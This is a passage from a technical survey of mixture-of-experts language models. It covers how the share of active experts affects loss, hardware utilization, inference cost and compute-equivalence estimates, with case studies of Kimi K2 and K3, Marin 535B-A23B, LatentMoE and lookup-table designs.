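Expert size is the only other design choice with an effect close to that of the activation ratio, and most of its benefit comes from moving away from full-sized experts. It does not explain the whole advantage, because under the Ling law a model with 3.1% of its experts active still has an efficiency leverage of 5.3 at 10²² FLOPs when its experts are as wide as d. Differences in expert size also make older results hard to compare with newer ones. The 2022 study by Clark and colleagues used full-sized experts and mostly one expert per token, a combination that also did worse than the general trend in *Slicing and Dicing*. The 2022 estimates of the MoE advantage are probably too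 low for current designs at any model size.

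## Whether hardware delivers the computation that sparsity saves

Developers pay for chips by the hour, and chips usually do less useful computation per hour when training a sparse model than a dense one. The FLOP savings that scaling laws predict are therefore larger than the savings in time and money. The gap depends on the model's layout, the chips and the software, and it differs between training and text generation.

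### Why a FLOP takes longer in a sparse model

Engineers measure the useful share of a cluster's capacity as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Sarkar and colleagues define it as

MFU = (6 × Na × tokens per step) / (time per step × number of chips × peak FLOPs per second per chip)

The numerator includes only the FLOPs the model mathematically requires. If chips recompute intermediate results to save memory, the extra work takes time but is not included.

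Communication is one reason MFU is lower in MoE models. The experts of a large model don't fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many. In every MoE layer, each token's vector travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, a study by Nvidia, estimate the cost of this for running Qwen3-235B-A22B on 64 GB200 chips:

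communication time / computation time = 5F / (4 × m × W) ≈ 9

F is the chip's peak speed (10¹⁶ FLOPs per second), W is the speed of the link between chips (900 gigabytes per second) and m is the width of an expert (1,536). The estimate counts only one of the three matrices in each expert. Counting all three lowers the ratio to about 3, so chips still spend more time sending tokens than processing them, unless they do both at once.

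This formula doesn't include the total number of experts or the number of active ones. The size of a transfer doesn't depend on the expert's width, so narrow experts perform less computation per transfer. By this measure, narrow experts are a bigger problem than sparsity.

Sparsity also replaces one large matrix multiplication with many small ones, which chips perform much less efficiently. In a dense layer, a chip that processes 8,192 tokens at once performs one large multiplication. With 2 of 96 experts active per token, the average expert receives only 171 of those tokens. Sarkar and colleagues found that treating the experts' work as a single large multiplication overestimates its efficiency by up to a factor of ten. In small models, the processor that issues instructions to the chip can also fall behind, leaving the chip idle.

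Large models also need pipeline parallelism, in which different chips hold different layers and pass small batches along. Chips holding later layers sit idle until the first batch arrives, and those holding earlier layers sit idle while the last batch finishes. With P stages and n small batches per step, the idle time equals (P − 1)/n of the computing time. Developers tend to use more stages when a model has more parameters to store.

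Software can hide some of these delays. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes Nvidia's training software, which runs the shared expert's computation while tokens are traveling to the routed experts.

### The best sparsity for a budget of FLOPs

Sarkar and colleagues released the most detailed study of these costs in August 2026. They first fitted a scaling law to about 150 MoE models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. With sparsity S counted in parameters and granularity G as d_ff/d_expert, the law is

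L = 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/(1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 × N^0.170 × G^0.951) + 0.313

Only the exponents on D and G are well determined. The other constants can vary jointly with little effect on the fit, so the predicted loss is more reliable than any single term.

In this law, sparsity helps only by allowing a larger total size and more training tokens. The table applies the law to a budget of 10²² FLOPs with G = 4, with the best model size for each level of sparsity. The last column shows how much longer each FLOP could take before the gain over the row above disappeared.

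| Parameters unused | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Loss | Break-even rise in time per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17 billion | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1.614 | |
| 90% | 38 billion | 3.8 billion | 440 billion | 1.570 | 84% |
| 95% | 62 billion | 3.1 billion | 540 billion | 1.549 | 36% |
| 98% | 121 billion | 2.4 billion | 690 billion | 1.529 | 35% |

Loss keeps falling up to the sparsest models Sarkar and colleagues tested, which left 98.1% of their parameters unused. For a given FLOP budget, therefore, no sparsity below the maximum tested is optimal, which agrees with the earlier law from Abnar and colleagues. The formula's predicted loss starts rising at about 99% sparsity, but Sarkar and colleagues note that the penalty near 100% comes from the form they chose, not from measurement. The lower rows of the table also assume more tokens per active parameter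 than the 70 in their longest runs.

### The best sparsity for a budget of chips and days

To estimate time, the team built a performance model from measurements of Nvidia B200 chips, including how fast they multiply matrices of many shapes and transfer data within and between machines. For each architecture, the performance model compares the possible ways of dividing the work among chips and uses the fastest that fits in memory. Its predictions of model FLOPs utilization (MFU) were off by 9% to 13% on average for models with 0.7, 5.4 and 18 billion active parameters.

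On 512 chips, the predicted time per useful FLOP rose steadily with sparsity, reaching 1.70 times that of the least sparse configuration. Expert size had a larger effect. With 95.8% of parameters unused, the finest experts took 2.66 times as long per FLOP as the coarsest.

According to the table, going from 70% to 98% unused would offset more than a threefold rise in time per FLOP, so a factor of 1.70 alone does not bring the optimal sparsity below the maximum. That happens only if time per FLOP rises especially steeply over the last steps in sparsity, or if the models no longer fit in memory.

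To find it, Sarkar and colleagues replaced the fixed FLOP budget with the FLOPs a cluster can deliver, which is its peak capacity over the training period multiplied by the architecture's own MFU. The number of training tokens becomes

D = (peak FLOPs per second × chips × time × MFU) / (6 × Na)

A sparser model with a lower MFU trains on less text than in the FLOP-based calculation. The team put the resulting amount of text, D, into the loss law for every architecture in a large grid and chose the one with the lowest predicted loss.

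In one example, a cluster of 32 chips runs for five days. With a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the loss law predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest design allowed, which leaves 98.5% of parameters unused. But the cluster cannot deliver that many useful FLOPs to any model with more than 96% of its parameters unused. The best design for this cluster is less sparse than the 98.5% design, and its predicted loss is 0.031 lower.

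For 256 chips and 20 days, the best design has 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion, so 95.6% are unused for any given token. It uses 2 of 96 routed experts and one shared expert, an activation ratio of 3.1%, and trains on 1.42 trillion tokens. Its predicted MFU is 12.4%. A design with fewer, larger experts would get 1.94 × 10²³ useful FLOPs from the same cluster, compared with 1.23 × 10²³ for the best design, but would end with a higher loss. The best design also does not minimize loss per FLOP.

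The assumed batch size of 2.1 million tokens partly explains the low MFU. With the chosen layout, each pipeline has eight stages and only eight small batches per step, so chips are idle for 7 of every 15 time slots unless the software interleaves the stages. For this amount of training, the Ling team's batch-size rule would give a batch of about 18 million tokens, which would remove most of the idle time. Sarkar and colleagues found that MFU levels off once there are at least four small batches per stage, and they leave choosing batch size and layout together to future work.

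The best share of unused parameters also showed no clear trend as budgets grew. It stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3% as the team varied the training time from 10 to 40 days and the cluster from 128 to 1,024 chips. The best active size hardly changed with training time but reached 58 billion parameters on the largest cluster. Neighboring designs were often nearly tied. The main example's budget is about 150 times that of the largest run used to fit the scaling law.

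### Whether real training runs followed the prediction

The team then trained four of the recommended designs on 64 chips, using more than 200 billion tokens for each design. The last two columns give MFU relative to the fastest run.

| Run | Active | Total | Unused | G | Relative MFU, predicted | Relative MFU, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 billion | 250 billion | 96.6% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
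| 2 | 5.6 billion | 126 billion | 95.6% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 8.5 billion | 66 billion | 87.2% | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 7.3 billion | 66 billion | 88.9% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The runs ranked by MFU exactly as predicted. The order of the two best runs by loss depended on how the team counted compute. For a given number of useful FLOPs, run 2 had the lower loss for most of training. Run 1 moved slightly ahead only near 10²² FLOPs, and the gap was too small to separate the curves. When the team counted chip time instead, run 1 overtook run 2 much earlier, because it got about 1.2 times as many useful FLOPs from the same hardware.

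This reversal is evidence that hardware efficiency can change which model is better, but not that a model can be too sparse. Run 1 is sparser than run 2, which is slower because its experts are half as wide. None of the runs left more than 96.6% of parameters unused, so they did not test the range where the method predicts that extra sparsity stops helping.

Runs 1 and 3 give a better test of how much sparsity lowers MFU, because they have the same active size, expert width and layout. The performance model predicted that run 1's MFU would be 36% lower than run 3's, but it was only 8% lower. By the loss law, run 1's extra stored parameters compensate for roughly 50% more time per useful FLOP. Run 1, the sparser design, is therefore clearly better at the measured MFU, though the two would be nearly tied at the predicted MFU. The true optimum is probably sparser than the method suggests, at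 least on 64 chips.

The losses are a weak test. With the published figures and the ten-day budget the team used to select the designs, the law predicts losses for all four that differ by less than 0.008, which is about the law's typical error on held-out runs.

Sarkar and colleagues also used a fairly basic version of the Megatron training software, without several newer methods for speeding up communication. They expect better software to change the best expert size, and it could also raise the best sparsity. Their evidence supports the general method of choosing the architecture and its layout together more strongly than it supports any particular percentage.

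### Generating text

During training, a model processes whole texts at once, so many tokens share each read of the weights from memory. During generation, it produces one token at a time for each user and reads the weights again at every step. Reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the batch size (the number of users served at once) largely determines the cost.

Elango and colleagues calculate that an expert in Qwen3-235B-A22B must process at least 1,418 tokens at once before arithmetic limits its speed on a GB200 chip. Their formula counts each 4-bit weight as a full byte; counting it as half a byte lowers the threshold to about 430. Since each token uses 8 of 128 experts, the system would need about 7,000 tokens in progress to give every expert 430. A dense layer with matrices of the same size would need only about 430 tokens in total.

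With small batches, many experts stay unused and the chip need not read them. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the expected number of experts that a batch of B tokens uses, when each token picks K of E at random, as

E × (1 − (1 − K/E)^B)

The table applies this to Ling-mini-beta and the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model that matched it.

| Users served at once | Routed experts read per layer, of 384 | Parameters read, MoE | Parameters read, dense |
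|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 8 | 86 | 4.2 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 32 | 245 | 11.3 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 128 | 377 | 17.2 billion | 6.1 billion |

For a single user, the MoE model reads about a seventh as many parameters as the dense one. They read the same number at about 13 users, and beyond that the MoE model reads more, up to 2.9 times as many. If the router tends to send tokens in a batch to the same experts, the MoE model keeps its advantage up to a larger number of users. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) encourages this overlap by keeping each token's few highest-scoring experts and filling the remaining places with experts already loaded for the batch.

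*The qs Inequality*, by two researchers at the chipmaker AMD, turns this into a general rule for large batches. Let s be the share of experts each token uses, and q the ratio of an equally good dense model's size to the MoE model's active size. If q × s is below 1, the MoE model reads more feed-forward weights per token than the dense one. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 routed experts, so with an assumed q of 5, the product is 0.16.

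The researchers then simulated both kinds of model on 64 chips. The dense counterpart of DeepSeek-V3 generated text 2.1 times as fast as DeepSeek-V3 with 1,000 tokens of context per user, 5.3 times as fast with 16,000 and 4.5 times as fast with 128,000. Communication caused the gap at short contexts. At long contexts, each user's key-value cache took up so much memory that batches had to be smaller, so each read of an expert's weights was shared by fewer tokens.

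These figures probably exaggerate the dense model's advantage. The researchers set its size from the share of experts in use, which is lower than the share of parameters in use. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, this gives a dense model of 73 billion parameters, whereas five times the 22 billion active parameters would be 110 billion. The researchers also assumed, without testing this, that the dense model was as good as the mixture-of-experts model.

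The available measurements come from small devices. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* concludes that the resources needed for inference depend on total parameters, not active ones. That is true of memory, but the study's speed measurements fit the conclusion poorly, since OLMoE ran faster than Gemma-2-2B even though OLMoE's file is much larger. This result would be expected if the device serves one user and reads only the experts it needs. The study tested only one MoE model and provides little evidence about servers with many users.

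### Sending smaller vectors

Elango and colleagues propose LatentMoE, which reduces both communication and weight reading. A learned matrix compresses each token's vector from d numbers to a smaller ℓ before it is sent to the experts. The experts work on the compressed vector, and another matrix expands their combined output back to d numbers. The router and shared experts still use the full vector. With ℓ = d/4, each transfer and each expert is a quarter of its former size.

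A designer can use the savings in two ways. The efficient version stores four times as many experts, which keeps total size the same, and activates the same number per token, which cuts communication to a quarter. The accuracy version also activates about four times as many, which returns communication to its original level. Elango and colleagues trained both versions and a standard MoE model on 300 billion tokens.

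| Model with about 95 billion parameters | Active | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE | 8.5 billion | 29.3 | 59.0 | 40.3 | 64.4 |
| LatentMoE, efficient | 5.6 billion | 34.8 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 63.6 |
| LatentMoE, accuracy | 8.4 billion | 34.9 | 62.2 | 41.5 | 64.9 |

The efficient version is the most relevant to the limits on sparsity because it lowers the active share of parameters from 9.0% to 5.9% at the same total size, reduces traffic between chips, and performs about as well as the standard model. A second set of models, trained on a trillion tokens and with most attention layers replaced by Mamba layers, which need less computation, gave similar results.

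The accuracy version runs at nearly the same speed as a standard model. On two H100 chips, it generated 12% fewer tokens per second at a batch size of 1 and 6% fewer at 128, but was slightly faster at two of the batch sizes in between. The team projects that a standard trillion-parameter model would need 350 billion more parameters to match it and would then be 1.24 to 3.46 times slower. This projection is much less certain than these measurements because it relies on a simulator and a curve fitted to the MMLU scores of six dense models.

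In tests on a 16-billion-parameter model, compression by up to a factor of four preserved quality, but greater compression reduced it. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that the factor of four came from trial and error, not from a general rule for choosing the compressed size and expert width together.

Developers have already adopted LatentMoE. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares a standard model that uses 6 of 128 experts with a LatentMoE model that uses 22 of 512, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a released model that uses LatentMoE. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a variant of LatentMoE and activates 16 of 896 experts, according to its developer's website.

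### Giving every expert an equal share of tokens

Uneven routing also wastes chip time, because the other chips sit idle until the chip with a popular expert finishes. Quantile balancing aims to send each expert the same share of tokens, which is K/E if each token uses K of E experts. After each training step, the method calculates the bonus each expert's score would have needed to reach that share, then applies it in the next step. It requires no penalty in the loss and no step size to tune.

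The quota is only a target because the bonuses come from the previous step and all change together. The bonuses are also difficult to calculate on large clusters because each chip processes only part of the batch. Existing versions, including those used for Kimi K3 and the open Marin project, approximate them. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate them exactly with little communication. In the least balanced layer of a model with 7.5 billion total parameters and 256 experts, this reduced the busiest expert's load over a full training step from 1.92 to 1.74 times the average.

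Speed depends more on balance within the small batches that chips process together, and there the busiest expert still received 6.4 times the average load. One bonus per expert cannot suit every small batch, because code and prose need different experts. Neitemeier and colleagues therefore added a correction to the router's training signal whenever an expert was overloaded in a small batch, which lowered the busiest expert's load to 4.5 times the average. After training on 100 billion tokens, the better-balanced model was slightly worse at predicting the test texts. In a comparison on 500 billion tokens, a variant of the correction left average accuracy about the same. The team ran each configuration once and did not measure how much time the better balance saved.

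Expert-choice routing guarantees equal loads because each expert selects a fixed number of tokens. In a model that generates text from left to right, an expert's selection during training could depend on later tokens, which do not exist yet at generation time. Diffusion language models avoid this problem because they refine many positions at once. Ni's team tested expert choice on them and found higher speed with no noticeable loss of quality.

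## How developers have chosen the activation ratio

Developers of large open models have moved toward lower activation ratios, in line with the scaling laws. But their ratios remain well above 0.8%, the lowest in the main experiments, and loss was still falling at that point. Several developers say they added experts because of a scaling law and stopped because of infrastructure, memory or a deadline.

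### The ratios in released models

Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, used two of eight experts per token in each layer. Deng (2026) points out in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that each expert was as large as the whole feed-forward layer of Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company. Mixtral therefore did about twice as much feed-forward computation per token as Mistral 7B. A year later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used 8 of 256 much smaller experts.

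The activation ratios in the table include shared experts.

| Model | Year | Total | Active | Active share | Routed experts used | Shared experts | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 | 0 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | 1 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 8 of 128 | 0 | 6.3% |
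| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | 1 | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 4 of 128 | 0 | 3.1% |
| Ling-1T | 2025 | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 5% | 8 of 256 | 1 | 3.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 2 | 2.0% |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 | 1 | 3.5% |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2026 | 535 billion | 23 billion | 4.3% | 8 of 384 | 2 | 2.6% |

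Most of the fall in the activation ratio came in a single year, between Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3. Since then, total size has grown fourfold, but the active share of most large models has stayed between 3% and 6%. Other models from 2026 are in or near this range. LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion total and about 48 billion active parameters (3.0%), and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion and 42 billion (5.1%). DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and 49 billion (3.1%), according to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

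Within a family, larger models tend to have a lower active share. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes models with 6, 26 and 400 billion total parameters, of which 17%, 12% and 3.3% are active. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, unrelated to Kimi K2, whose two MoE models have 36 and 375 billion total parameters, of which 11% and 6.1% are active.

This fits the finding by Abnar and colleagues that larger models should be sparser. But a family's active share can fall as its models grow, even if the activation ratio stays the same, because attention makes up more of a small model. The Ling 2.0 models all have the same activation ratio, though their active share falls from about 9% in the smallest to 5% in Ling-1T.

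### Kimi K2's sparsity law

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, based Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek-V3 but increased the number of routed experts from 256 to 384. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) justify the increase with their own scaling law. They define sparsity as the number of experts stored divided by the number used, excluding the shared expert, so Kimi K2 has a sparsity of 48.

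The small-scale experiments always used eight routed experts and one shared expert per token and varied only the total number of experts. Active parameters and FLOPs per token therefore stayed constant. Training and validation loss both fell as the total number of experts rose. The table shows how much compute the fitted scaling law predicts is needed to reach a validation loss of 1.5.

| Sparsity | Routed experts stored | Compute needed, relative to sparsity 48 |
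|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 128 | 1.39 |
| 32 | 256 | 1.15 |
| 48 | 384 | 1.00 |

Going from 8 to 16 saves about 18% of the compute, and going from 16 to 32 saves another 17%. Going from 32 to 48 saves 13%, although it is only a 1.5-fold increase. The savings therefore show no sign of leveling off by 48.

The law gives an effect in the same direction as the joint law of Tian and colleagues, but a smaller one. For going from 64 to 384 experts, it predicts a saving by a factor of 1.69, while theirs predicts about 1.9 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 2.3 at 10²². The two teams used different optimizers and probably different budgets, so a gap of this size is not surprising.

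Bai and colleagues stopped at 48 because more experts make the infrastructure more complex. By Kimi K2's published dimensions, each expert has 44 million parameters in each of 60 layers, so going from 256 experts to 384 added about 340 billion parameters. The team accepted 50% more expert storage to save 13% of the compute. The weights and gradients took up about 6 terabytes of memory across each group of 256 GPUs. The scaling law covers only the benefit of extra experts and does not predict 48 as an optimum, so the team had to judge how much added complexity was acceptable.

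Serving costs had a clearer effect on attention. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another, and Kimi K2 has 64. In Moonshot's tests, doubling the number of heads lowered validation loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. By the rough conversion used earlier, that is worth at least 10% of training compute, about as much as the last step in sparsity. But with 128,000 tokens of context, 128 heads would have raised inference FLOPs by 83%. Moonshot expected customers to use the model for long tasks, so it chose 64 heads.

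Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per total parameter, which is below the 20 at which mathematics scores peaked in the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues. It still scored 49.5% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, without extended reasoning. A ratio below 20 therefore doesn't prevent a model this large from doing well at mathematics, though a less sparse version might have done better.

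The team also partly addressed the shortage of good text by using another language model to rewrite passages in different styles. This shortage matters more for sparse models because they overfit to repeated text sooner. In a test on an early version of Kimi K2, training for ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, while training for one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. For the full training set, the team rewrote each large collection of text at most twice.

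### Kimi K3: a smaller share of experts in use, but more active parameters

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses 16 of 896 routed experts. By Moonshot's measure, this is a sparsity of 56, slightly higher than Kimi K2's 48. Yet the active share of parameters rose from 3.1% to 3.7%, because active parameters more than tripled while total parameters grew 2.7-fold.

The two measures moved in opposite directions because Moonshot enlarged the parts of the model that are always active about fivefold from Kimi K2, but the active routed experts only 2.3-fold. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to speed up the newer model's text generation, each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or 33 million parameters, and there are 92 MoE layers. The 16 experts chosen in each layer therefore account for about 49 billion active parameters. The other 56 billion are in attention, the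 shared experts and other parts that every token uses. The same calculation for Kimi K2 gives 21 billion active parameters in routed experts and 11 billion elsewhere.

Moonshot's stated reason for Kimi K3's design has more to do with total size than activation ratio. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argued that post-training of open models had improved while their size remained near a trillion parameters, and that if they stayed at that size, they would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed models. DeepSeek took a different approach with V4 Pro, using less than half as many active parameters as Kimi K3 and putting more emphasis on processing long texts efficiently.

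Moonshot's Kimi team reports that Kimi K3 uses its training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. This figure covers all the changes between the models, including new attention layers, new connections between layers, and better data and training methods. The lower activation ratio probably contributed little. If the gains in Kimi K2's scaling law continue at the same rate, raising sparsity from 48 to 56 saves only about 5% of compute. Kimi K3 also activates more experts and makes each one smaller, which may have helped separately.

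Training 896 experts per layer created three problems, which Deng describes along with Moonshot's solutions:

- The combined output of the chosen experts varied in size from token to token. A normalization step now rescales it before it rejoins the rest of the model.
- Each expert multiplies two internal values, and the product could become large enough to cause numerical errors. A new activation function limits one value to 4 and the other to 25, so the product cannot exceed 100.
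- Some experts attracted far more tokens than others. Moonshot used quantile balancing to even out the load.

Even with quantile balancing, some chips can get more work than others within a training step. Moonshot's training software, MoonEP, therefore places temporary copies of busy experts on other chips. The Kimi team proved that perfect balance is always possible if each chip has room for as many copies as it has experts of its own. With the 896 experts spread over 32 chips, each chip holds 28 and needs room for at most 28 copies. Every chip then processes the same number of tokens, so none has to wait for the others.

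These methods made a low ratio practical, but they rely on large groups of well-connected chips. Kimi recommends serving the model on systems with at least 64 chips. Moonshot released the weights of an updated model, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026. Its main architectural change is to attention in 24 of the 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

### Marin: a deadline and a rack of chips

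Practical limits helped determine the size of Marin 535B-A23B, a model from Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as it runs them. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists six factors, beginning with the deadline and the best size for the training compute. The team received 768 Nvidia GB200 chips on July 15, 2026, and wanted the best possible model by December. It planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve.

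Dial says the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) the team achieved mattered more than inference speed or how efficiently an architecture learned. Each week, the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than starting immediately. Sarkar and colleagues built the same trade-off into their method, but they used a performance model where the team used measurements.

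Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, explains that the team first planned a model with 360 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, the largest that fit on one rack with the team's original training method. A rack guaranteed 64 working chips with a combined 11.6 tebibytes of memory. Connections within a rack are 18 times as fast as those between racks, so spreading one copy of the model over several racks would have been slow.

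The original method, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), stores a different part of the model on each chip. Before computing a layer, each chip gathers a temporary copy of that layer's weights from the others, then processes its own tokens. In the 360-billion-parameter design, experts held about 97% of the weights, so these copies were almost entirely experts. They needed memory beyond the permanent 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state.

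Expert parallelism leaves each expert on its own chip and moves the tokens' vectors instead. No chip has to collect all the experts in a layer, so the same rack could hold a model with 535 billion total parameters and the same number of active parameters. This lowered the active share from 6.4% to 4.3%. The team also adopted LatentMoE, which shortened the vectors sent between chips from 6,144 numbers to 3,072.

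Kimi K2's law gives an estimate of the gain from the larger size. If the two Marin designs differed only in the number of experts, the smaller one would have had about 256, compared with 384 in the final model. With eight experts active, sparsity would rise from 32 to 48, which saves 13% of the compute. The larger model was therefore worth choosing as long as expert parallelism did not reduce MFU by more than about 13%.

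The final run's MFU was 21.5%. The team's software gave each expert a fixed number of places for tokens, and 3.4% of the assignments did not fit. Each token was routed to eight experts, so roughly one expert was missing for every four tokens. Partway through training, the team switched to a version that allows transfers of unequal size.

Marin finished training on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At the reported MFU, and assuming a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for each chip, the run would take 70 days, close to the planned 80. The schedule left little room for a slower design, even one that learned more from each FLOP.

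The team also wanted to avoid a failed run. It had already trained two MoE models, one with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters (12% active) and one with 67 billion and 2 billion (3%). Both finished within 1% of their predicted loss. Dial explains that any large departure from those designs would have made this evidence less useful, so such a change needed a larger expected benefit. The team had experience with active shares both above and below the 4.3% it finally chose.

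### Laws, serving costs and imitation

The Ling 2.0 models are the most closely tied to a published scaling law, which came from the Ling team itself. But that law predicts further gains below the models' activation ratio of 3.5%, so it cannot by itself explain why the team did not go lower.

A.X K2, a South Korean model, follows the same logic without an exact formula. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes increasing the number of experts from 192 to 256 while holding the active size at 33 billion parameters. The scaling laws support this kind of change most consistently.

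Memory was a more important limit for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a very sparse design for local use. Its 117 billion parameters, stored at about four bits each, fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Adding experts would have lowered the activation ratio but made the model too large for that GPU.

On larger systems, communication often limits how low the activation ratio can go. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) cites experience at DeepSeek and StepFun as evidence, and keeps the activation ratio constant when scaling up a model. LatentMoE can relax this limit by reducing communication.

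Developers sometimes offer a dense model and an MoE model of nearly the same size. The K2-Horizon family includes a dense model with 32 billion parameters and an MoE model with 36 billion total and 4 billion active. Their weights need similar amounts of memory, but the dense model does about eight times as much computation per token. The smallest model, at 0.9 billion parameters, is dense and meant for phones with little memory. The family's other dense models copy the depth, width and attention heads of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

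Researchers also copy activation ratios from earlier work. Wan and colleagues explain that they took their choice of 8 active experts out of 288 from earlier scaling laws and from public models trained at around 10²⁴ FLOPs, the scale they wanted to predict. They did not optimize it for the compute budgets in their own study.

The popularity of ratios between 2% and 4% is only weak evidence that they are best, because developers read the same papers, reuse the same software and start from designs that already work, especially DeepSeek-V3. Eight active experts may be common for the same reason. Released models also differ in data, size and training methods, so comparing their test scores would not show which ratio is better.

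### Lookup tables instead of experts

Some developers store parameters in n-gram lookup tables instead of adding more experts. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, such as a two-word name. The model uses the n-gram formed by the last few tokens to find a row in a large table, then adds the vector stored there to its calculations. Finding a row takes about the same amount of computation whether the table has a million rows or a billion.

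The row needed from a lookup table depends only on the text, so the system can identify it before the model starts computing. The system can therefore keep the table in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory, and fetch the row in advance. It can't identify the experts that early because a router chooses them from the results of earlier layers.

In January 2026, DeepSeek researchers published a lookup module called Engram and a law for dividing parameters between experts and lookup tables. They kept total parameters and compute fixed and moved some of the inactive parameters from experts to a table. Loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when the table held about 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. The model had to reconstruct common phrases through computation if the table was too small, and had too few experts for work that depends on context if it was too large.

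They then compared a 27-billion-parameter model with a table to an ordinary MoE model of the same total size and compute. The model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The larger gain on reasoning is unexpected if a table only stores facts. The researchers suggest that the early layers no longer have to recognize familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

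The Chinese company Meituan has used lookup tables in very different proportions across its LongCat models. An embedding table holds about 45% of the parameters in LongCat Flash Lite, while n-gram embeddings hold about 8% of those in LongCat 2.0 (135 billion of 1.6 trillion). The first share is above DeepSeek's optimum and the second is below it, but that optimum comes from much smaller models than LongCat 2.0 and may not apply at that scale.

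Tables also make the active share harder to interpret. A token uses only a few rows, so a table adds to total parameters but hardly to active ones. Without its n-gram embeddings, LongCat 2.0 would have an active share of about 3.3% instead of 3.0%, with the same experts and activation ratio.

### What is unknown about closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the total or active parameter counts of their leading models. Google has said that earlier Gemini models were mixtures of experts, but not how many experts they had or how many they used. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the best closed models have lower activation ratios than the open ones, or whether their developers have found a ratio below which performance gets worse.

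Outside estimates of active parameters can be far off. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it gave the total size and the number of experts but not the active parameter count, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* noted. An early estimate put the count at 50 billion, but Moonshot's technical report later that month gave 104 billion. The estimate was wrong even though the activation ratio was public, because the ratio doesn't show how large the attention layers and shared experts are. For closed models, outsiders don't know the ratio either.

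## What the scaling laws imply for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use training compute to predict the capabilities of future models, because a dense model's loss falls predictably as its compute rises. This is harder for an MoE model. Its training compute depends on active parameters and so leaves out what the stored experts add, while its total size counts every parameter as if each token used it. To compare the model with a dense one, a forecaster has to multiply its training compute by its efficiency leverage (EL), and the scaling laws give different values for it.

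### One model in dense terms

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, worked out an MoE equivalent of Llama 3 405B, Meta's dense model with 405 billion parameters. The equivalent has 70 billion active and 2 trillion total parameters, and trains on the same 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

Llama 3 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

MoE equivalent: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

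Nesov rounds these to 4 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁴. The MoE model looks about a sixth of Llama's size by raw FLOPs and five times its size by total parameters, although the two should reach the same loss.

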